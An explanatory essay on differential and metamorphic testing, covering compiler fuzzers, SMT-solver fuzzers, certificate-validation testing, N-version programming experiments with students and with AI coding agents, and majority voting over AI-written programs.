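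Csmith generates random C programs for testing compilers. Yang, Chen and colleagues used it for three years and reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of eleven compilers (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). These included 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

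The main difficulty was undefined behaviour. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of it, as well as 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. For example, suppose x is the largest number its type can hold, and a program tests whether x + 1 > x. A compiler may treat the comparison as always true, or it may do the addition, wrap round to the most negative number and get "false". The standard allows both, so two compilers can disagree about this program without either being wrong.

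The engineers at Digital looked for such violations only after two compilers had disagreed. Csmith avoids them while it builds the program:

1. It picks a construct that C's grammar allows at the current point, such as a loop or an assignment.
2. It chooses the variables and functions that the construct uses, or creates new ones.
3. It works out where each pointer might point and which variables the new code might read or change.
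4. It keeps the new code if this analysis shows that it is safe. Otherwise it discards the code and tries again.

Some hazards are hard to rule out in advance, so Csmith also adds checks that run with the program.

| Hazard | How Csmith avoids it |
|---|---|
| Using a variable that has no value yet | Sets each variable near its declaration and forbids jumps over that line |
| Integer overflow | Replaces risky arithmetic with functions that check the operands first |
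| Reading past the end of an array | Limits loop counters and forces other indexes into range |
| A result that depends on evaluation order, as in `p + func()` when `func` may change `p` | Discards the call and generates a different expression |
| Following a pointer to a variable that no longer exists | Tracks every pointer and never uses one that may be invalid |

Each generated program prints a checksum of its global variables. The standard gives the program only one meaning, so if it prints different checksums when compiled by two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. This holds only if the compilers use the same integer sizes, so Yang and colleagues compared only compilers that did. About 10% of the generated programs seemed never to finish, so they ran the programs with a time limit.

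One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, failed on this short function:

```c
int foo (void) {
  signed char x = 1;
  unsigned char y = 255;
  return x > y;
}
```

The right result is 0, because 1 is not greater than 255. The compiled function returned 1, even with optimisation switched off.

Most of the wrong-code bugs that Yang and colleagues examined were in optimisations, and the most common cause was a faulty check of whether an optimisation was safe. One version of LLVM simplified "x is 0 or x is less than −3" to "x is less than −3", which gives the wrong answer when x is 0. The simplification is valid only if the first constant is smaller than the second. LLVM checked this but compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers, which turned −3 into a very large positive number, so the check passed.

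These bugs affected real users. At least eight times, application developers independently reported a wrong-code bug that Csmith had already found. GCC's developers marked 25 of the bugs as serious enough to block a release. Yang and colleagues estimate that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines.

Csmith found compiler bugs without reaching much new code. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 of its random programs to GCC's own test suite, the share of GCC's lines that the tests executed rose only from 75.13% to 75.58%. The existing tests had probably already run most of the faulty lines, but not with the combinations of data and language features that caused failures.

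### The verified compiler CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found bugs in it, but all the wrong-code bugs were outside the part the proof covered.

Six of the CompCert bugs were in the front end, which reads the source code and had not been proved correct at the time. For example, CompCert 1.6 compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)` to code that returned 0. The correct result is 1, because `1 && x` is always 0 or 1. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly in response to these reports.

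Two other bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44432, which does not fit in the 16 bits reserved for it. The description omitted this limit because CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject numbers that were too large. The assembler did reject the number, so the mistake did not lead to wrong results.

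Csmith found no faults in CompCert's optimisations, although most of the bugs it found in GCC were in optimisations. By early 2011 Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find wrong-code errors. This is good evidence for the value of the proof, but only for the part of C that Csmith generates, which then excluded floating-point numbers, strings, recursion and dynamic memory allocation.

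### YARPGen and later compiler testing

*Random testing for C and C++ compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) reports that YARPGen, a newer generator, found more than 220 bugs in GCC, LLVM and other compilers. A generator that picks constructs evenly may seldom produce code that a particular optimisation can improve, so YARPGen favours patterns that suit the optimisations under test. The paper reports that this made LLVM apply those optimisations 20% more often on average, and GCC 40% more often.

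The same researchers later rebuilt YARPGen to test loop optimisations. Their 2022 presentation *YARPGen* lists 120 new bugs, 40% of which were wrong-code bugs. Of the 120, 61 were in GCC and 27 in LLVM, even after years of testing with Csmith. Two were in Alive2, a tool that checks whether LLVM's optimisations are correct. *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* gives a final count of 122.

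Compiler developers use these generators too. *Practical fuzzing for C/C++ compilers* (Stannard, 2024) describes their use at the chip designer Arm, where bugs that make the compiler generate wrong code take priority over crashes. Stannard aims the tests at bug-prone parts of the compiler, such as the rules for passing values between functions and support for new processors.

### Why a wrong "unsatisfiable" matters

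SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". An SMT solver extends a SAT solver from true/false variables to numbers, text and other data. If some values make a formula true, the solver returns "sat" and can supply those values, called a model. If no values do, it returns "unsat".

Verification tools rely on "unsat" as proof that a program has no failures of a certain kind. To check the faulty `integer_sqrt` function, for example, a tool could query the solver for an n below 2⁶³ whose result r breaks the rule r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². The right answer is "sat", because n = 4503599761588224 breaks the rule. If the solver wrongly returned "unsat", the tool would report that the function was correct for every n in the range.

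Anyone can check an SMT solver's "sat" answer, like a SAT solver's, by substituting the values it returns into the formula. An "unsat" answer provides no values to substitute, so unless the solver also supplies a proof, running a second solver may be the only practical check.

Dynamic symbolic execution also relies on a solver. If the solver wrongly returns "unsat" for a path through the program, the testing tool treats that path as impossible and never tests it.

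### OpFuzz's operator swaps

Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere tested SMT solvers with random formulas in 2009. In *New SMT debugging tools available*, Barrett (2009) told a mailing list of solver developers that the two had found "an impressive number of bugs". Brummayer released the tools, including one that shrinks failing formulas, and Barrett wrote that many developers had already vowed to run them before every release.

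Ten years later, SMT solvers still had many bugs to find. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) describes OpFuzz, a tool written in only 212 lines of Python. OpFuzz takes an existing formula, replaces one operator with another that accepts and returns the same kinds of value, and runs two solvers on the result. It then makes further replacements, typically 200 to 400 for each starting formula.

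One bug in the solver Z3 took two replacements:

| Change | Formula |
|---|---|
| Starting formula | 2a/a > a × a > 1 |
| Replace the "greater than" signs with "equals" | 2a/a = a × a = 1 |
| Replace the second multiplication with division | 2a/a = a/a = 1 |

If a is not zero, 2a/a equals 2, so the last formula is false. If a is zero, both fractions are 0/0. SMT-LIB, the common standard for solver input, lets a division by zero take any value, including 1. The formula is therefore satisfiable, but Z3 returned "unsat".

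The replacement operator has to have a compatible type. If OpFuzz had changed "greater than" to multiplication in the starting formula, the result would have been a number instead of a true or false statement. Both solvers would have rejected the formula before reaching the code OpFuzz was meant to test.

Between September 2019 and September 2020, Winterer and colleagues filed 1,092 bug reports against Z3 and another solver, CVC4. The developers confirmed 819 and had fixed 685 by the time their paper appeared. They rejected 122 reports because the testers had configured the solver wrongly, and marked 106 as duplicates.

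The confirmed bugs included 184 in which a solver gave the wrong verdict, 157 of them in Z3. Users and developers had reported fewer than 150 such bugs in Z3 in more than three years before any of these testing campaigns began. The other 27 were in CVC4, where earlier testing tools had found at most five.

Finding some of these bugs did not require a second solver. CVC4 once answered the formula a × b = 1 with a = −3/2 and b = −1/2, whose product is 3/4. A solver can detect this kind of error by checking its own model against the formula.

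### Language models that write formula generators

Solvers keep gaining features, and testing each new feature requires a generator that can produce suitable formulas. Some researchers have asked language models to write the formulas directly. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) reports that about half of these formulas were invalid, and calling a model for every test is expensive.

Once4All instead uses a model to write the generators, which can then run without it:

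1. GPT-4 reads the documentation for a feature and writes a grammar for it.
2. GPT-4 turns the grammar into a Python program that generates random pieces of formula.
3. The program produces 20 samples, and the solvers try to read them.
4. If any sample fails, GPT-4 receives the error messages and corrects the program, for up to ten rounds.

Once4All then takes formulas that have exposed bugs, removes some of their parts and fills the gaps with newly generated ones. This preserves structure that might be needed to trigger a bug. For example, one bug in cvc5, the successor to CVC4, occurred only if the formula contained "there exists a whole number f", although f appeared nowhere else in it.

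Sun and colleagues ran about ten million formulas through Z3 and cvc5. They reported 45 bugs, of which the developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. Three of the bugs in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years. Eleven of the 45 involved new features or features that only one solver supports, which earlier tools could not test.

When only one solver supports a feature, Once4All compares different versions of that solver, though this misses any fault the versions share. If one solver returns "sat" and the other "unsat", Once4All checks whether the first solver's model satisfies the formula. If it does, the "unsat" answer is wrong.

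Most of the bugs that these tools found were crashes:

| Tool | Programs tested | Bugs | Crashes | Invalid models | Wrong code or wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith | GCC, LLVM | 281 | 186 | – | 95 |
| OpFuzz | Z3, CVC4 | 819 | 501 | 102 | 184 |
| Once4All | Z3, cvc5 | 45 | 35 | 6 | 4 |

(OpFuzz's total includes 32 bugs of other kinds.) The last column counts the bugs that took comparison to find. A tester could have found the others by running one program alone. Comparison was needed for about a third of Csmith's bugs but less than a tenth of Once4All's. Once4All is therefore good evidence that a language model can write useful input generators, but weaker evidence about the value of comparison.

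### Frankencerts and website certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the server sends a certificate, which is a statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. That authority may hold a certificate from a higher one, and the chain should end at an authority the browser already trusts. The software that sets up encrypted connections, under a protocol called TLS, has to check the signatures, the dates and any limits on what each certificate permits. If it accepts a false certificate, an attacker who can intercept the connection can pose as the bank.

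In 2014, Brubaker, Jana and colleagues tested these checks in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*. They collected 243,246 real certificates by scanning the internet, broke them into parts and randomly recombined those parts with some artificial ones. The resulting "frankencerts" had the right format but often broke the rules for valid certificates.

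Tests of certificate validation can include invalid certificates because a checker is supposed to reject them. Csmith, by contrast, has to avoid invalid programs because compilers may treat them differently. Unusual invalid certificates are especially useful as tests because an attacker can construct them deliberately.

Brubaker and colleagues ran 8,127,600 frankencerts through libraries including OpenSSL, GnuTLS, MatrixSSL and NSS, and compared which ones each library accepted. They grouped the certificates by the libraries' responses and found 208 discrepancies, which they traced to 15 root causes. Some discrepancies were harmless, because the X.509 certificate standard leaves certain choices open, but others were serious security flaws.

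MatrixSSL accepted certificates in an old format, version 1, without checking whether their owners were allowed to issue certificates to others. Anyone with a valid version 1 certificate could act as a certificate authority and issue a false certificate for any website. GnuTLS had a similar flaw. Its developers meant it to accept version 1 authorities only if the user's computer already trusted them, but a mix-up between two settings made it accept any of them. None of the real certificates in the collection triggered this bug.

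Some libraries correctly rejected a certificate but gave a misleading reason. If a certificate was both expired and self-signed, NSS reported only that it had expired. Safari and the Linux version of Chrome had the same problem. Users often ignore expiry warnings because the usual cause is a careless administrator, so they might have continued to an attacker's site. A test that compared only "accept" and "reject" would have missed these errors.

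Later tools choose their inputs more deliberately. NEZHA mutates existing inputs and keeps, for further mutation, those that produce a new combination of responses from the programs. *Coverage-guided differential testing of TLS implementations based on syntax mutation* describes several other approaches, including one that builds certificates from the rules in the published standards and another, HVLearn, that tests how libraries match a certificate to a website's name.

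These efforts have not removed the disagreements. *Investigating the Health State of X.509 Digital Certificates* compared libraries on 30 million certificates from public websites. The certificates had improved over five years, but the libraries still differed significantly in which ones they accepted as valid.

### What made comparison work

The three kinds of software had several advantages in common:

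| | Compilers | SMT solvers | Certificate libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature implementations | GCC, LLVM and others | Z3, CVC4 and its successor cvc5 | OpenSSL, GnuTLS, NSS and others |
| Common standard | C99 | SMT-LIB | X.509 |
| Output to compare | A checksum | "Sat" or "unsat" | "Accept" or "reject" |
| Source of inputs | A 40,000-line generator | Existing formulas | Certificates from the internet |

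Each test also took little computing time. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues compiled a million programs with 21 versions of GCC and LLVM, using five optimisation settings for each version. These compilations, about 105 million in all, took 20 machines about a week and a half.

Comparison worked better because different teams had written the programs being compared. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most of the bugs were in code that works on a compiler's internal form of the program, which differs widely between compilers.

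A new AI-written program usually takes little computing power to run, and its developer can often make it print results in a form that a computer can compare. But it usually lacks a mature alternative to compare it with and a common standard that both should follow. Suppose an AI assistant writes a payroll program for one company. No other software follows exactly the same pay rules, and the only specification may be a prompt and a staff handbook. If neither covers an employee who changes jobs in the middle of a month, two correct programs may calculate different pay.

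A language model can write a second payroll program, but the new program will still have common faults that years of use would have exposed. If each program is wrong on 5% of payslips, the two may disagree on up to 10%, and somebody has to investigate those disagreements. Frequent failures also hide rare ones. Yang and colleagues found that testing went best when developers quickly fixed the common bugs, which is one reason the researchers concentrated on GCC and LLVM.

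A new program also has no past inputs like the formulas OpFuzz started from. This gap may be easier to fill, since Once4All used a language model and written documentation to create its input generators. The payroll developer would still have to write down which combinations of contract, working hours and leave are valid.

AI-written code is much easier to check when it reimplements an existing kind of program, such as a C compiler or a certificate library, because the standard, other implementations and many test inputs already exist.

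## Judging how far agreement between implementations can be trusted

Two programs that agree may both be wrong. The risk depends on how often two or more implementations fail on the same input, which is called a coincident failure. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers agree on a wrong result, but coincident failures have been much more frequent in experiments with smaller programs written from a single specification.

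### The launch interceptor experiment

Researchers first studied coincident failures because of N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, every version runs on each input, and the majority's output counts as correct. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million. Some advocates concluded that testers could run two versions on huge numbers of inputs and accept every output on which the two agreed.

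Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system from the same specification. The program reads a set of radar points, evaluates fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million test cases.

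The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about this experiment and a recent repetition, gives 127 as the number expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

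Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision that the programs had to use. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. If the points are on a line, that angle can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another fail on 37 of those same inputs.

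Every shared fault involved students from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the student with the most real-time programming experience wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

Two programs can fail on the same input, a coincident failure, and still produce different wrong outputs. Each program produced 241 yes/no results, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of them was wrong. Two failing programs could therefore have been wrong about different results, and comparing all 241 would have revealed the difference. The final output, the launch decision, has only two possible values, so two programs that get it wrong always agree on it. Comparing intermediate results as well is safer when the final output is a yes or no.

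### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment's programming process was too casual, its 200 tests were inadequate and its problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own experiment, in which six teams each used a different programming language. Of the 82 faults those teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

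In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that it is a mistake to count only identical faults, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. They found no evidence that their critics had measured how often versions failed together. The critics' specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. Later testing and inspection of the six programs written to that specification found eleven more faults, including another identical pair. The numbers are small, but they suggest that ordinary testing removes unique faults more readily than shared ones.

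David Eckhardt of NASA later led a similar study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, its development method was close to the critics' own, and it also found that failures were not independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) credits Les Hatton with showing in 1997 that several versions can still improve reliability in practice when their failures are correlated. Knight and Leveson's data support him. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one version to 0.00004 for a majority vote of three, or about one seventeenth. If the failures had been independent, the vote's failure rate would have been about 0.000001, roughly one fortieth of the actual rate.

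This shortfall matters most where failures must be extremely rare. Knight and Leveson say that aviation regulators' requirements for critical systems usually mean at most one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

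### Why separately written programs fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a probability model that explains these results. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly produced version fails on input x. The randomness comes from who writes the program if the programmers are human, and from random sampling during code generation if a language model writes it. θ varies because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Its average over the inputs the program will receive is p, the failure rate of a typical version.

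Now take two versions whose authors had no contact. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The overall chance that both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs, written E[θ²]. The variance of θ is defined as Var(θ) = E[θ²] − p², which gives

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and versions written independently fail together more often than p² predicts.

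Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on all the others. A typical version then fails on one input in 1,000.

| | If failures were independent | If θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One version is wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two versions are both wrong | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A majority of three is wrong | 3 in 1,000,000 | 2.8 in 10,000 |

For a yes/no output, agreement between two versions therefore lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, agreement would lower it to about 1 in 1,000,000.

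In this example, two versions that stop when they disagree give fewer wrong outputs than three that vote, but they stop on about 18 inputs in 10,000. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that worked this way. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the automatic control of the slats and flaps. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Testers can also stop when versions disagree, because they only have to investigate the disagreement.

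Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions produced by two different methods, A and B. Each method has its own failure probabilities, θ_A and θ_B, and

P(both fail) = p_A·p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. If each method fails on 1% of inputs and the two sets do not overlap, the versions never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. In theory, then, the second version should come from a method with different weaknesses.

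### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 language models, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Each of the resulting 69 configurations had one attempt, and 48 produced a program that passed all 200 acceptance tests. Ron and colleagues then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of their own reference implementation.

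More than half of the programs, 27, never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when 115.36 would be expected if the programs failed independently. This comparison understates the problem because it counts each input only once, no matter how many programs failed on it. The 17 Rust programs alone had 419 coincident failures, compared with an expected 4.91.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) have a circumcircle of radius 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains all three. If the given radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

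The mistake occurred in all three languages and with several agents. In 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Codex was the only agent whose accepted programs never failed.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This is convincing for two conditions about angles, where two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but differ at the required precision. It is less convincing for the circle condition, because whether three points fit inside the circle has only one right answer. Knight and Leveson also did not blame their specification for the shared faults they reported in 1986. A simpler explanation for the circle mistake is that the circumcircle formula is familiar and gives the right answer on most inputs.

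The experiment covers a single small problem, with one program per configuration. The models may also have seen the specification in training, since Knight and Leveson published it with their paper.

### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for every group of three programs. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups of three. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 had no failures.

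Much of the improvement in the mean comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and added 218 failures to the average for single programs. The other 47 programs averaged only 173 failures, and voting's improvement over that average is much smaller.

The number of failure-free groups is also less impressive than it looks, because a group of three always votes correctly if two of its members never fail.

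| Members that never failed | Groups | Groups with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 2,925 | 2,925 |
| Two | 7,371 | 7,371 |
| One or none | 7,000 | 1,548 |

The first two rows contain 10,296 of the 11,844 failure-free groups. These groups are still of some use to a developer who doesn't know which programs are faulty, but they only show that most of the programs were right. In the last row, the vote succeeds only if the faulty programs fail on different inputs, which happened in 22% of the groups.

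The published totals fit a pattern in which 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on ten more. Under this pattern, 5,406 groups of three contain at least two of the 18 programs and 46 contain both of the others, for a total of 5,452, exactly the number of groups that failed at least once. On the 419 inputs, a program picked at random would be wrong 37.5% of the time, and a majority vote of three would still be wrong 31% of the time.

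In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) generated programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They then calculated the gain from majority voting as a share of the gain expected if programs failed independently. For example, if single programs solved 80% of problems, voting raised this to 84%, and independence would have raised it to 90%, the share would be 0.4.

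| Versions in the vote | Share of the gain, three versions | Share of the gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The choice of models mattered most. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least similar failures, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three versions and 69% with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone, compared with 0.97 for the strongest pair. A developer should therefore test the best available model on its own before paying to run several versions and vote on their outputs.

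Different failures can also have the same cause. In one problem, programs had to decide whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed the tests in 16 patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of where the values were. Programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

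Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models, and the stronger models in their study had more distinctive failures. On the other hand, they argue that contest problems, which are short and precisely specified, are a best case for independence, so versions of ordinary business software may share even more failures.

### Selecting a program by agreement

DiffCodeGen, which returns the most typical member of the larger of two groups of AI-written programs, also relies on agreement. It measures the difference between two programs as the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. He and colleagues tested it on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, with 18 versions per problem:

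| Model | One version | Selected from 18 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 47.4% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.5% | 91.2% |

On a different set of problems from the same collection, GPT-4.1 nano gained only 1.5 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from the first few versions. On the original set, GPT-4.1 nano reached 51.9% with four versions and 53.8% with eight.

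Broad agreement did not guarantee a right answer. For 293 of the 511 problems in that test, at least 90% of the versions fell into one group. But DiffCodeGen solved only about 278 problems in total, so at least 15 of those 293 answers were wrong. The real number is probably higher, since some correct answers must have come from problems with less agreement.

He and colleagues acknowledge that the method can select a wrong program with high confidence if most versions share a misconception or the request is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks for "the three highest scores" in the list 90, 90, 80, 70 and wants 90, 90, 80, but 60% of the time the model writes code that drops duplicates and returns 90, 80, 70. A single version is right 40% of the time. Adding versions makes the more common reading more likely to win, so a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and a majority of 17 only 20%.

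The same 17 versions are much better at revealing the ambiguity. The chance that all of them share the misreading is about 1 in 6,000, so if any test input contains a tie, the tester will almost certainly see a disagreement. Showing the user an input on which the groups differ is therefore better than silently accepting the majority's answer.

### Making agreement more informative

Using different models is the easiest way to reduce coincident failures, but the two 2026 experiments show that it does not prevent all of them. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, votes with more than one model achieved 44% of the possible gain, compared with about 25% for votes within one model. The circumcircle mistake still occurred with several agents and models. Rewording the prompt or switching the programming language makes less difference.

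A developer can also ask for a different algorithm. It is probably better to name one, because one of Nogueira and colleagues' prompt styles asked for unconventional solutions and had little effect. For the circle problem, one program could use a geometric formula while another searches a fine grid of possible centres for one that is close enough to all three points. The search is slow and approximate, but it does not need the circumcircle. Neither experiment tested naming the algorithm, so the argument for it rests on Littlewood and Miller's model.

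Two programs written from one specification will both inherit any error in it. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which two formal specifications were written independently and checked for consistency before anyone wrote the programs. In another project, one person wrote three specifications in different notations, so any misunderstanding could pass into all three. A misunderstanding can also pass from a prompt into a language model's paraphrase of it. For a payroll program, someone else should write the second specification directly from the employment contracts and pay agreements. The Shape of Code notes that people often suspect shared specifications of causing the same mistakes in different programs, but its author knows of no published study that tests this.

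A different kind of check can expose a mistake that every version shares. If all the programs report that the three points above do not fit inside a circle of radius 6, a tester can show that they are wrong by measuring the distances from (5, 0) to the points, which are 5, 5 and 1, all less than 6. The tester does not need to know how the programs work, but a check written by the same language model may contain the same misreading.

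## Testing relations between outputs: metamorphic testing

A tester who has only one program can still compare its outputs with each other. Suppose a program reports that sin(12) is about −0.5366. Few people could confirm that, but sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, so the tester can run the program again on π − 12 (about −8.8584). If the two outputs differ by more than rounding error, the program is wrong on at least one of the inputs.

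This method is called metamorphic testing. The rule about sines is a metamorphic relation, which must hold between the outputs for two or more related inputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the input the tester starts with (here 12) the source input, and the input the tester constructs from it (here π − 12) the follow-up input.

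The relation can be an inequality instead of an equation. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a search engine, which should not find more results after the user adds a word to the query. Google reported about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", so it satisfied the relation.

### Origins and the shortest-path example

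Programmers used such relations before they had a name for them. For example, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's self-tester checks that P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the general method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). They observed that testers usually learn nothing more from a test once the program has passed it, and proposed assuming that the program is still faulty and using the passed test to design new ones.

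One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly finds 25 in sixth place. The tester then searches for its neighbours, 18 and 40, which should be in fifth and seventh place. The program reports that neither is in the list, because it skips one number each time it moves to the upper half.

Another example is a program that finds the shortest route between two towns. If all roads run both ways, the length of the route must not change when the start and the end trade places. Suppose that S and A are 1 km apart by road, S and T are 2 km apart, and A and T are 5 km apart. The program keeps the shortest distance it has found to each town and always visits the nearest unvisited town next. From there it should update a neighbour's distance only if the new route is shorter. The faulty version in the paper updates it every time:

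| Request | Distances at first | What the program does | Reported length |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to T | A: 1, T: 2 | Visits A and replaces 2 with 1 + 5 | 6 |
| T to S | S: 2, A: 5 | Visits S and stops | 2 |

The two lengths differ, so the program is faulty, and the tester can conclude this without knowing the shortest route.

A follow-up input can also depend on the first output. The program returned a 6 km route from S to T through A, so the tester can ask for the distances from S to A and from A to T. These should add up to 6 km, but the program returns 1 km and 3 km. Unlike swapping the start and the end, this check also works on one-way roads.

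### The procedure

1. List changes to the input that have a known effect on the correct output.
2. Write each one as a relation, with the conditions under which it holds.
3. Generate source inputs at random or take them from existing tests.
4. Construct the follow-up inputs and run the program on all of them.
5. Investigate every violation. Either the program or the relation is wrong.

For the payroll program, the list might begin like this:

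| Change to the input | Expected effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| List the employees in a different order | Every payslip stays the same | None |
| Remove one employee | The other payslips stay the same | Nobody shares a team bonus |
| Add an hour of work | Gross pay does not fall | The employee earns an hourly wage |
| Record one shift as two shorter ones | Pay stays the same | The rules depend only on total hours |

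A forgotten condition causes false alarms. If a team shares a fixed bonus, for example, removing one member correctly raises the others' pay.

Even a valid relation is only a partial oracle. A violation shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. Outputs that satisfy the relation may still all be wrong. A payroll program that taxes everyone at the wrong rate would pass all four checks in the table. A program that returns 2·sin(x) satisfies sin(π − x) = sin(x), and so does one that always returns 0. Adding the relation sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 exposes both, because their outputs give totals of 4 and 0.

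### Two relations for the square root function

The faulty `integer_sqrt` function shows how much depends on the choice of relation. If r is the right answer for n, then r ≤ √n < r + 1. Doubling everything gives 2r ≤ √(4n) < 2r + 2, so the answer for 4n must be 2r or 2r + 1. This is a valid relation, and it looks like a reasonable test. Here are the function's outputs around n = 9999999999999999:

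| Input | Function returns | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| n − 1 = 9999999999999998 | 99999999 | 99999999 |
| n = 9999999999999999 | 100000000 | 99999999 |
| n + 1 = 10000000000000000 | 100000000 | 100000000 |
| 4n = 39999999999999996 | 200000000 | 199999999 |

The answers for n and 4n are both wrong, but the second is exactly twice the first, so the relation holds and the test misses the fault.

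Testing more inputs would not help, because the faulty function satisfies this relation for every n up to the largest number that floating point can hold. A floating-point number consists of binary digits and a power of two, and multiplying by 4 changes only the power. The computer therefore rounds n and 4n in the same way, and the square root it calculates for 4n is exactly twice the one for n. If a number has whole part r, its double has whole part 2r or 2r + 1, as the relation requires.

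A second relation is that the answer may rise between n − 1 and n only if n is a perfect square. The function's answer rises from 99999999 to 100000000 at n = 9999999999999999, which is not a perfect square. This violates the relation, so the test detects the fault.

The choice of source inputs matters too. If the tester draws n at random below 2⁶³, about one draw in 3.1 billion violates the second relation, whereas one in 5.9 million exposes the fault in a comparison with an exact implementation. The rates differ because, near the top of the range, the function typically gives the same wrong answer for more than a thousand consecutive numbers below a perfect square, and the result rises only at the first of them. Testing n = k² − 1 for random k works better but exposes the fault for only about one k in 64, because for most k the function is already wrong at k² − 2.

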